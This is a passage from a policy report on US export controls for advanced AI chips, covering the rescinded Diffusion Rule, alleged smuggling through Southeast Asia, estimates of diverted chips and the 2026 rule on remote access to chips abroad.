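CSIS found the absence of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the top tier especially striking, because all four had strongly supported US security initiatives after Russia invaded Ukraine. It expected them to feel bitterly slighted. It also questioned a tier that put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, and suggested that India's history of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality might explain their places. Nonalignment and neutrality might make Washington doubt that a country would follow its controls in a crisis, but they are not evidence that chips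 leak from that country.

In 2007 BIS had published criteria without naming countries, but in 2025 it named the countries and described the criteria only in general terms. A government left out of the top tier therefore could not tell what it would have to change to get in. Even an agreement with Washington would only have doubled its cap.

### The arguments over the caps

The security case for national caps started from the fact that the United States cannot inspect every data center in the world and that smugglers need suppliers with spare chips. According to CSIS, the caps were meant to leave fewer surplus chips in circulation and steer large orders to companies that officials could audit. The White House also argued that the rule would keep the training of leading models in the United States and allied countries while the rest of the world continued to build on US technology.

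Supporters could add that the caps would affect few countries, because more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters was in the top tier, according to industry data that CSIS cited. CSIS replied that this ignored fast-growing countries. Malaysia's developers were on course to expand the country's data center capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS expected it to be hit hardest. But the same data also support the caps, because ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. Some of this growth would therefore have given a Chinese company the computing power that BIS wanted to limit.

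US technology companies were divided over the framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, supported it in a submission to the government, arguing that US leadership in AI depended on keeping an advantage in computing power. Mondaq reports that several other prominent firms criticized it for burdening American business without addressing the security problem. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, published three blog posts about it between December 2024 and February 2025, and CSIS attributed their escalating tone to Oracle's plans in Malaysia.

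The main foreign policy objection was that caps would push friendly countries away. The Diplomat predicted that dividing the world into tiers might produce the opposite of what Washington intended. CSIS doubted that middle-tier governments would accept staying a generation behind. It thought they were unlikely to switch to Chinese chips soon, because Huawei was one to two generations behind and could not make up the shortfall. It worried more that a group of them would gradually build their own, less advanced alternatives. The rule also exempted published models from its controls on weights, which gave developers a reason to release their models openly, and Chinese companies were already strong in open models.

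Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for another Washington think tank, shared the concern about alienating allies. She wanted the United States to supply its partners with plenty of computing power below the most advanced level, subject to security conditions, and to keep the training of leading models at home. The rule had a similar aim, and the dispute was largely over how much to allow and how to present it to partners.

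A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that had needed relatively little computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued that this had dramatically lowered the barrier to spreading AI, just as Washington was trying to control it. Egan argued that R1 fitted a known trend, in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. She also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips. If she is right, chip controls still slow the most ambitious projects but cannot keep older capabilities from spreading for long.

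Some critics wanted clear conditions in place of fixed national caps. Burnham (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, proposed letting customers buy freely if they screened foreign investment, matched US export controls, protected their research and were aligned with US foreign policy. The last condition would bring back much of the political judgment in the tiers. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, a think tank's submission on a successor rule, recommended strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold US controls. It also recommended technology that verifies a chip's location.

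### Withdrawal

Gibson Dunn wrote in late January 2025 that enough of the framework would probably survive the change of government for companies to start preparing. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

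The department argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS also complained of tensions with trading partners relegated to "second-tier" status. These objections did not address whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

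The rule remained law for another 18 months because an announcement does not repeal a regulation. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the announcement was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies had to decide how much to rely on the promise of non-enforcement. Meanwhile, BIS kept the 2023 license requirements in force, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

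BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the remote access rule it released on November 16, 2026, writing that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule has no national caps, but the five countries it added to the license requirement had all been in the middle tier.

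## Chip smuggling through Southeast Asia

From October 2023 until November 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia could in practice buy advanced AI chips without a US license, unless its ultimate parent was based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Sending the chips on to China without a license was illegal. Prosecutors, customs officers and journalists have described billions of dollars' worth of servers that allegedly went to China anyway. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but much of the other evidence consists of charges not tested in court or gaps in company and customs figures.

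### How a lawful sale turns into smuggling

Usually, a company in a country with no license requirement buys servers and tells the manufacturer that it will use them itself. The manufacturer relies on this end-user statement and delivers the servers. The company, or a broker working with it, then ships them to a customer in China. The chips are still subject to the EAR after the first sale, so this second shipment breaks US law even if no American takes part.

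Chinese customers pay enough to make smuggling worth the risk. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Selling them is not illegal in China, so most of the legal risk falls on the people who arrange the export.

Southeast Asia shares some of the features that made Dubai useful to smugglers in the 2000s, including free trade zones and a large volume of legitimate trade. A data-center boom in the region also gave new companies a believable reason to order thousands of chips. Malaysia did not require permits to export US-origin AI chips until 2025.

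### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they conspired to sell servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer that the indictment calls Company-1. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1 and on to China.

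Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it was buying and that most of the servers ended up in China.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that the defendants used dummy servers in warehouse inspections to mislead the company's auditors and later a Commerce Department inspector.

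Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He may now become a witness, but his plea does not decide the case against the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea.

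Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive said the individuals had deceived the company. In August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

The indictment does not name Company-1. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the end customers. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba (Quartz, 2026), and Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro.

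In a smaller case, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand.

### Singapore's fraud cases

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, the chief executive and head of sales of the local technology company Aperia, with defrauding a server supplier, which they later named as Dell. According to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, prosecutors added charges on March 6 accusing the pair of also misleading Super Micro about who would receive its servers. In April 2026, they charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell.

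Lim's charge resulted from a police investigation into 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Each fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Wei and Woon had not been convicted when the police announced Lim's charge.

Prosecutors told the court that the transactions were worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). About $250 million of this related to Wei and Woon, and $140 million to a third man, Li, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip, not a customs check.

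The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, but it was not clear whether they stayed there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026). Their final location matters less in a fraud case than in an export control case, because the alleged crime is making a false statement to the supplier. Prosecutors can therefore win without tracing any chips to China, and a conviction would not prove that the chips went there.

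### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming business. It became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips and had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Much of its equipment was for data centers in Malaysia.

According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so. Some may have gone to China, but the chips could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

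US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, and Singapore is running its own.

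On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The listing is an administrative judgment about risk and does not prove smuggling. A week earlier, the two departments had promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

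Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. One of the listed companies, Apex, belongs to Alibaba and had a financing arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it would challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

If Nvidia kept to its own list, it had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS acted. Other suppliers had no such list to follow. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay.

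### Seizures in Malaysia and a rack in Shanghai

On June 5, 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in transit through the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipment was worth 52.9 million ringgit, and its paperwork described it as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On October 15, customs officers intercepted another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, in the same zone.

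Customs officials believed that the October shipment came from a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They said the syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions at the next destination. In both cases the servers had arrived from abroad and were going to another Asian country, but the officials did not name it, so the seizures do not establish a route to China.

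On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center. It had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained every required permit and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations, and had asked the customer to explain. The rack is a small quantity, but its history is much better documented than that of most chips in the smuggling estimates, and it shows that a contract barring resale does not always prevent it.

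### Renting chips in the same countries

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips in Southeast Asia without smuggling any. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). Its inquiry found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips.

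The report and the ministry's finding could both be right, since US rules at the time generally allowed such rentals, with restrictions on particular users and uses. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and their owner did not have to lie about their location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, the Chinese company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore and later registered one in Malaysia at the data center's request. The company seems to have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but registering a local subsidiary is not the same as exporting chips illegally.

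Some rentals that were lawful in 2025 would need a license under the November 2026 rule. Counts of smuggled chips for earlier years rightly exclude rentals, so they understate how much computing power Chinese companies obtained through the region.

### How many chips reached China

The main estimates of chip smuggling cover all routes into China, including those outside Southeast Asia. They come from two think tanks and a newsletter, and none is a direct count.

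The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers used press reports and online listings to model the likely number of sellers and multiplied that by the likely sales of each. As a check, they looked at the stock sellers claimed to have, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they warned that sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

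An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figures into 2025. Epoch AI then combined two methods. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that counts a more powerful chip as more than one H100). It also estimated sales by dealers in China, which gave about 700,000.

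| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS.

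Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. The allegations it lists add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any allowance for false allegations, total smuggling would be about 350,000 if these were 80% of it and 2.8 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI's median guess was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it wrote that the evidence could not settle the true rate.

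Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list's total: Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, and including the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were. It also listed about 15,600 H100s from the Singapore cases, although the Singapore charges contain no allegation that the servers went to China.

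The evidence from dealers is independent of those cases. In July 2025 the Financial Times reviewed contracts and interviewed people involved in the trade, and estimated that sales of restricted Nvidia chips in China had exceeded $1 billion in three months. Some of those chips may also be covered by the Super Micro indictment, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

### Nvidia's "no evidence" statements

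In July 2025 Nvidia still maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a repost of the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. It also argued that building data centers from smuggled products was a losing proposition. The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia was involved in the trade or knew that its products were going to China.

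By then Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The listing shows that Nvidia knew of official concern about one of its largest customers in the region while it was still issuing its blanket denial. It does not prove that Nvidia had found diversion, because a company might take that step as a precaution after investigators ask for its records.

Nvidia also says it cannot see what happens to its products once they leave authorized channels. If so, its lack of evidence does little to show that diversion is rare. Its staff did, however, count chips at Megaspeed's sites and visit buyers after some very large orders. Gigabyte's tracing of the Shanghai rack has since provided the kind of physical evidence that Nvidia said did not exist.

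### What trade figures can and cannot show

Trade statistics seemed useful for finding smuggling hubs. In March 2025 Taiwan exported about $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work, reached $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

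Neither surge shows that the chips were re-exported from Malaysia. Developers there were building data centers quickly, and buyers had a reason to order before the Diffusion Rule's compliance date in May. The figures are also rough, because TrendForce puts the same month's computer exports from Taiwan at $2.4 billion, and a broad category such as computer systems includes machines with no controlled chips.

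Singapore's figures are even harder to interpret, because the goods billed there differ greatly from the goods delivered there. Nvidia long reported sales by the country where it billed the customer, and many multinational companies pay through a Singapore office for equipment they use elsewhere. If a cloud company's Singapore office paid $250 million for 10,000 H100s that went straight from Taiwan to its data center in Malaysia, Nvidia's accounts would show $250 million of sales to Singapore, while Singapore's customs would record no imports. An analyst comparing the two might conclude that 10,000 chips had vanished, although they were all in Malaysia, as the buyer had said they would be.

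Delivery records alone can also mislead, because they would make Singapore look unimportant even though companies there may sign the orders and make the promises about end users. Megaspeed was a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, so its chips would be listed under Singapore in billing records and under Malaysia in delivery records. Aperia's servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and would appear in both. Investigators need to know who bought the chips, where they arrived and whether they are still there. National totals for billing or delivery provide only part of this information.

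Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records gives better evidence. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI called the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, as the airport seizures suggest, but less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China. However, countries often count goods in transit differently, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips.

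C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in individual shipping records. It found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The total is less than 1% of Epoch AI's Malaysian gap, partly because C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, which would exclude servers that smugglers described as computer components. Vietnam already needed a license for such chips, but India did not, and India was not among the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026.

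## The 2026 US license requirement for five countries

When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. In July, Bloomberg reported that officials had drafted one requiring licenses for AI chips going to two countries, Malaysia and Thailand, because they suspected companies there of passing chips to China. The draft would also have formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

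Malaysia had some warning, as its officials said in May 2025 that the Trump administration was pressing them to tighten their export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). That summer, the country began requiring permits to export US-origin AI chips, and a former BIS official thought this might persuade Washington to treat Malaysia more leniently. By August, officials had finished reviewing the repeal and expected to release it soon.

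BIS released the rule 15 months later, with a longer list of countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The list includes Malaysia despite its permit requirement, although a draft law had been enough to keep the UAE from being listed in 2007. BIS created a separate license requirement for data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

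The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote the rule and directed the work, according to BIS (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions. President Trump defended Lutnick on the day the rule came out, saying Lutnick had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China, according to News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). The dispute matters because the rule leaves many decisions to BIS officials, who work in Lutnick's department.

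The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies at once, but BIS can revise it after public comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

### Terms for the five countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, or related software and technology to any of the five countries. Because most advanced chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are made, the requirement covers shipments from Taiwan as well as from the United States. It also covers transfers within each country. If a data center in Kuala Lumpur sold its Nvidia servers to a local competitor, it would need a license. Shipments already on their way on November 19 could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

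Officials review applications case by case. They weigh the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the destination's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). Governments can improve on the last two factors, an opportunity the Diffusion Rule's tiers did not give them. But buyers can't influence either factor, so a Thai hospital with a clean record could wait longer or be refused because Thai customs officers had ignored a US request.

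Under the 2023 rule, ordinary buyers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan needed a license, but officials presumed approval. If BIS kept that policy when it restored the 2023 requirement, a Singaporean bank now faces stricter review than a Vietnamese one. The same rule has easier terms for the UAE, where officials presume approval of most applications.

Listing a country also affects its chip designers. Contract factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed two ways to rebut this presumption for designers based in the five countries or in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or with an ultimate parent there. A Singaporean start-up may therefore need BIS's approval as a designer before a Taiwanese factory can deliver its chips without a license. Designers based in Israel, which is not on the list, cannot get "authorized" status,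 one of the routes past the presumption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The exemption for US companies

A shipment to the five countries needs no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For example, Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without applying to BIS, while a Malaysian company would have to apply for the same servers.

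In return, the exporter must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report covers:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
- the quantity and date.

BIS therefore learns about these shipments after they happen. If an exporter sent 5,000 H100s to a US-owned site in Indonesia on December 1, 2026, the report would not be due until January 4, 2027.

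A US parent company has assets, staff and licenses that American authorities can reach, so it has more to lose than a newly formed foreign trading company. That makes it reasonable to treat it as a lower risk, but a US company can still be dishonest. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the deception began with a co-founder of a California company. The reports also come from the exporter, so they are limited by what the exporter knows about the recipient. A smuggler might set up a US company to receive the chips, although investigators would then have a name, a product list and a date to start from.

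The exemption covers only the destination requirement. BIS made no exception for US companies in the worldwide data center control, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same Microsoft site would need a license to rent a large enough number of its chips to a Chinese customer.

### Adding countries and punishing evasion

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The official consulted does not have to agree. Under the 2010 Iran sanctions law, the process instead starts with a report to Congress from the Director of National Intelligence.

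BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the possible consequences: import restrictions, new license requirements, a downgrade of the country's export control status, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

Import restrictions and a downgrade could hurt a country far more than the chip licenses do. Singapore and Malaysia are in Group B, whose members get favorable treatment for various other goods, so losing that status could affect companies that have never bought an AI chip. US import restrictions could hurt exporters of any kind. As in 2007, BIS may achieve more by threatening these measures than by imposing them, but only if the governments believe the threat. BIS has not said how much evasion a government would have to tolerate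 to trigger them, or what would count as tolerating it.

### What evidence BIS gave for each country

BIS gave one justification for the whole list. It was concerned that companies were sending controlled equipment to China and other restricted destinations without permission, and it judged that the five countries carried "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Public evidence of diversion is strongest for Malaysia. Customs officers seized servers there twice in 2026, and Gigabyte has since traced a rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. The evidence for Singapore consists of the fraud prosecutions and the investigation of Megaspeed. For Thailand, it is the Super Micro case, if Bloomberg correctly identified the buyer as a Bangkok firm. None of these cases involves Indonesia. It is one of the largest importers of AI chips, so smugglers would have many chips to divert, but this does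 not show that they have diverted any.

The case for listing Brazil is weaker still. According to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026), the rule names no Brazilian company and offers no evidence of diversion in the country. Queiroz called the listing preventive. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) attributes two reasons to the US government, the rapid growth of Brazil's data centers and the Chinese company Huawei's cloud operations there. It adds that Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. But The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) argues that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list. Officials may have given their reasons outside the rule.

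Neither reason is evidence of smuggling. Data center growth resembles the trade-volume criterion in the 2007 proposal, since smuggled chips are easier to hide where more chips are imported. Huawei's presence is a more specific reason, but Huawei has needed a license to buy these chips anywhere in the world since 2023, because its headquarters are in China. A country-wide license requirement adds protection against Huawei only if the company would otherwise use Brazilian front companies, and nobody has publicly alleged that it would.

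According to The Brazilian Report, the most likely explanation is a data center at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. Omnia, which belongs to the investment firm Pátria, is building it with the energy company Casa dos Ventos to serve ByteDance. Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* reports that the project could cost more than 200 billion reais, including 108 billion for equipment by 2035, and that its first phase is due to open in 2027. Planners expect up to 15 cargo flights of equipment a month.

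If Pecém is the reason, BIS was worried about a Chinese company remotely using chips that stay in Brazil, not about diversion of chips to China. That would be a strange reason to list a whole country, because BIS dealt with remote access in the other half of the rule, which applies to data centers wherever they are.

### Renting chips from a data center abroad

Computing power rented abroad could make up a quarter of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to projections by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, where data centers have rented chips to Chinese customers since the first US controls in 2022.

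BIS had long treated such rentals differently from exports, advising companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In November 2026 BIS controlled the chips used to provide the service, rather than the service itself. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

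A data center reaches the threshold with 750 H100s if each chip is rounded to 16,000 TPP, or with 758 at the exact figure of 15,832. It would need fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s, using the conversions that CSIS applied to the Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let a small buyer import more than twice as much each year without a license.

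Suppose a Finnish company runs a data center in Finland and rents some of its chips to a Chinese company. Finland is not on any list that would require a license for the chips themselves.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the data center | Is a license needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.8 million | 40% | Yes, under the new control |
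| 1,000 | 700 | 11.2 million | 70% | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 control |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.2 million | 35% | No |
| Two linked sites with 1,000 each | 400 at each | 12.8 million | 40% | Yes, under the new control |

Linked sites are data centers whose networks let them share work as a single pool. Without this provision, a provider could stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings.

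The second row depends on an older rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Many companies took this to mean chips that the Chinese company would buy or receive. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that the older rule also covers a data center where a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". The Finnish company could therefore rent 700 of its 1,000 chips to the Chinese company only with a license, although it would be below the new threshold. If it bought another 500 chips for other customers, the Chinese company's share would fall to 47% and neither control would apply.

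A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in all, without any of the data centers crossing the threshold. This would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. If the company linked the sites into a single pool, the sites would probably count as one.

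It is less clear how the limit applies when one data center has several Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to the computing power provided to a single company and advises operators to track each customer group. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale refer to companies in the plural. On that reading, customers' computing power would be combined, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would trigger the requirement.

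### What suppliers have to know

The new control applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use, so BIS requires the supplier to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. The supplier can still go ahead if it resolves the doubt first.

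Under a normal knowledge test, a supplier can reduce its liability by asking fewer questions. The presumption removes that advantage when a data center withholds information, but it helps much less when the data center lies. A fake customer list would be easier to produce than the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case.

Suppliers also have to look beyond the data center's direct customers. BIS wrote that the control covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Read literally, this means that if a French AI company rented 800 H100s at a data center in Finland and sold its model to a Chinese carmaker, the data center's next shipment could require a license. A chip supplier probably could not discover such a sale unless the French company disclosed it.

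The license requirement also covers changes of use after delivery. If a data center that bought its chips for German customers later rents 800 of the H100s to ByteDance, BIS treats the switch as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient of this rule and keep a record of the warning.

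Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that BIS did not explain what happens to an operator whose application is still pending on that date. The meaning of "restrictions" also matters to operators, because a data center that cannot buy replacement parts or newer chips may lose its other customers too.

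### The exception for recommendation systems

The data center control does not apply to computing power that a provider supplies only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that selects videos for TikTok users or products for online shoppers. The software must only rank, filter or suggest things, so the exception does not apply if it can also generate text, images, video or code. Suppliers that use the exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks they made.

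Compliance will be difficult to verify. The same chips can rank videos and train language models, and the data center may not be able to tell which its customer is doing. Katten also noticed a passage in the rule's introduction that seems to contradict the exception. Under that passage, operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a license. It is also uncertain whether the exception helps an operator whose main customer is a Chinese company, because BIS wrote it for the new control and not for the 2023 one.

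Pecém shows how the two halves of the rule combine. If the data center ran only TikTok's recommendations, it might qualify for the exception, but its owners would still need a license to bring the chips into Brazil, because that requirement applies regardless of use. In Finland, the same project would at least not have needed the destination license. If BIS did have Pecém in mind, the listing adds control over chips that the exception would otherwise have allowed.

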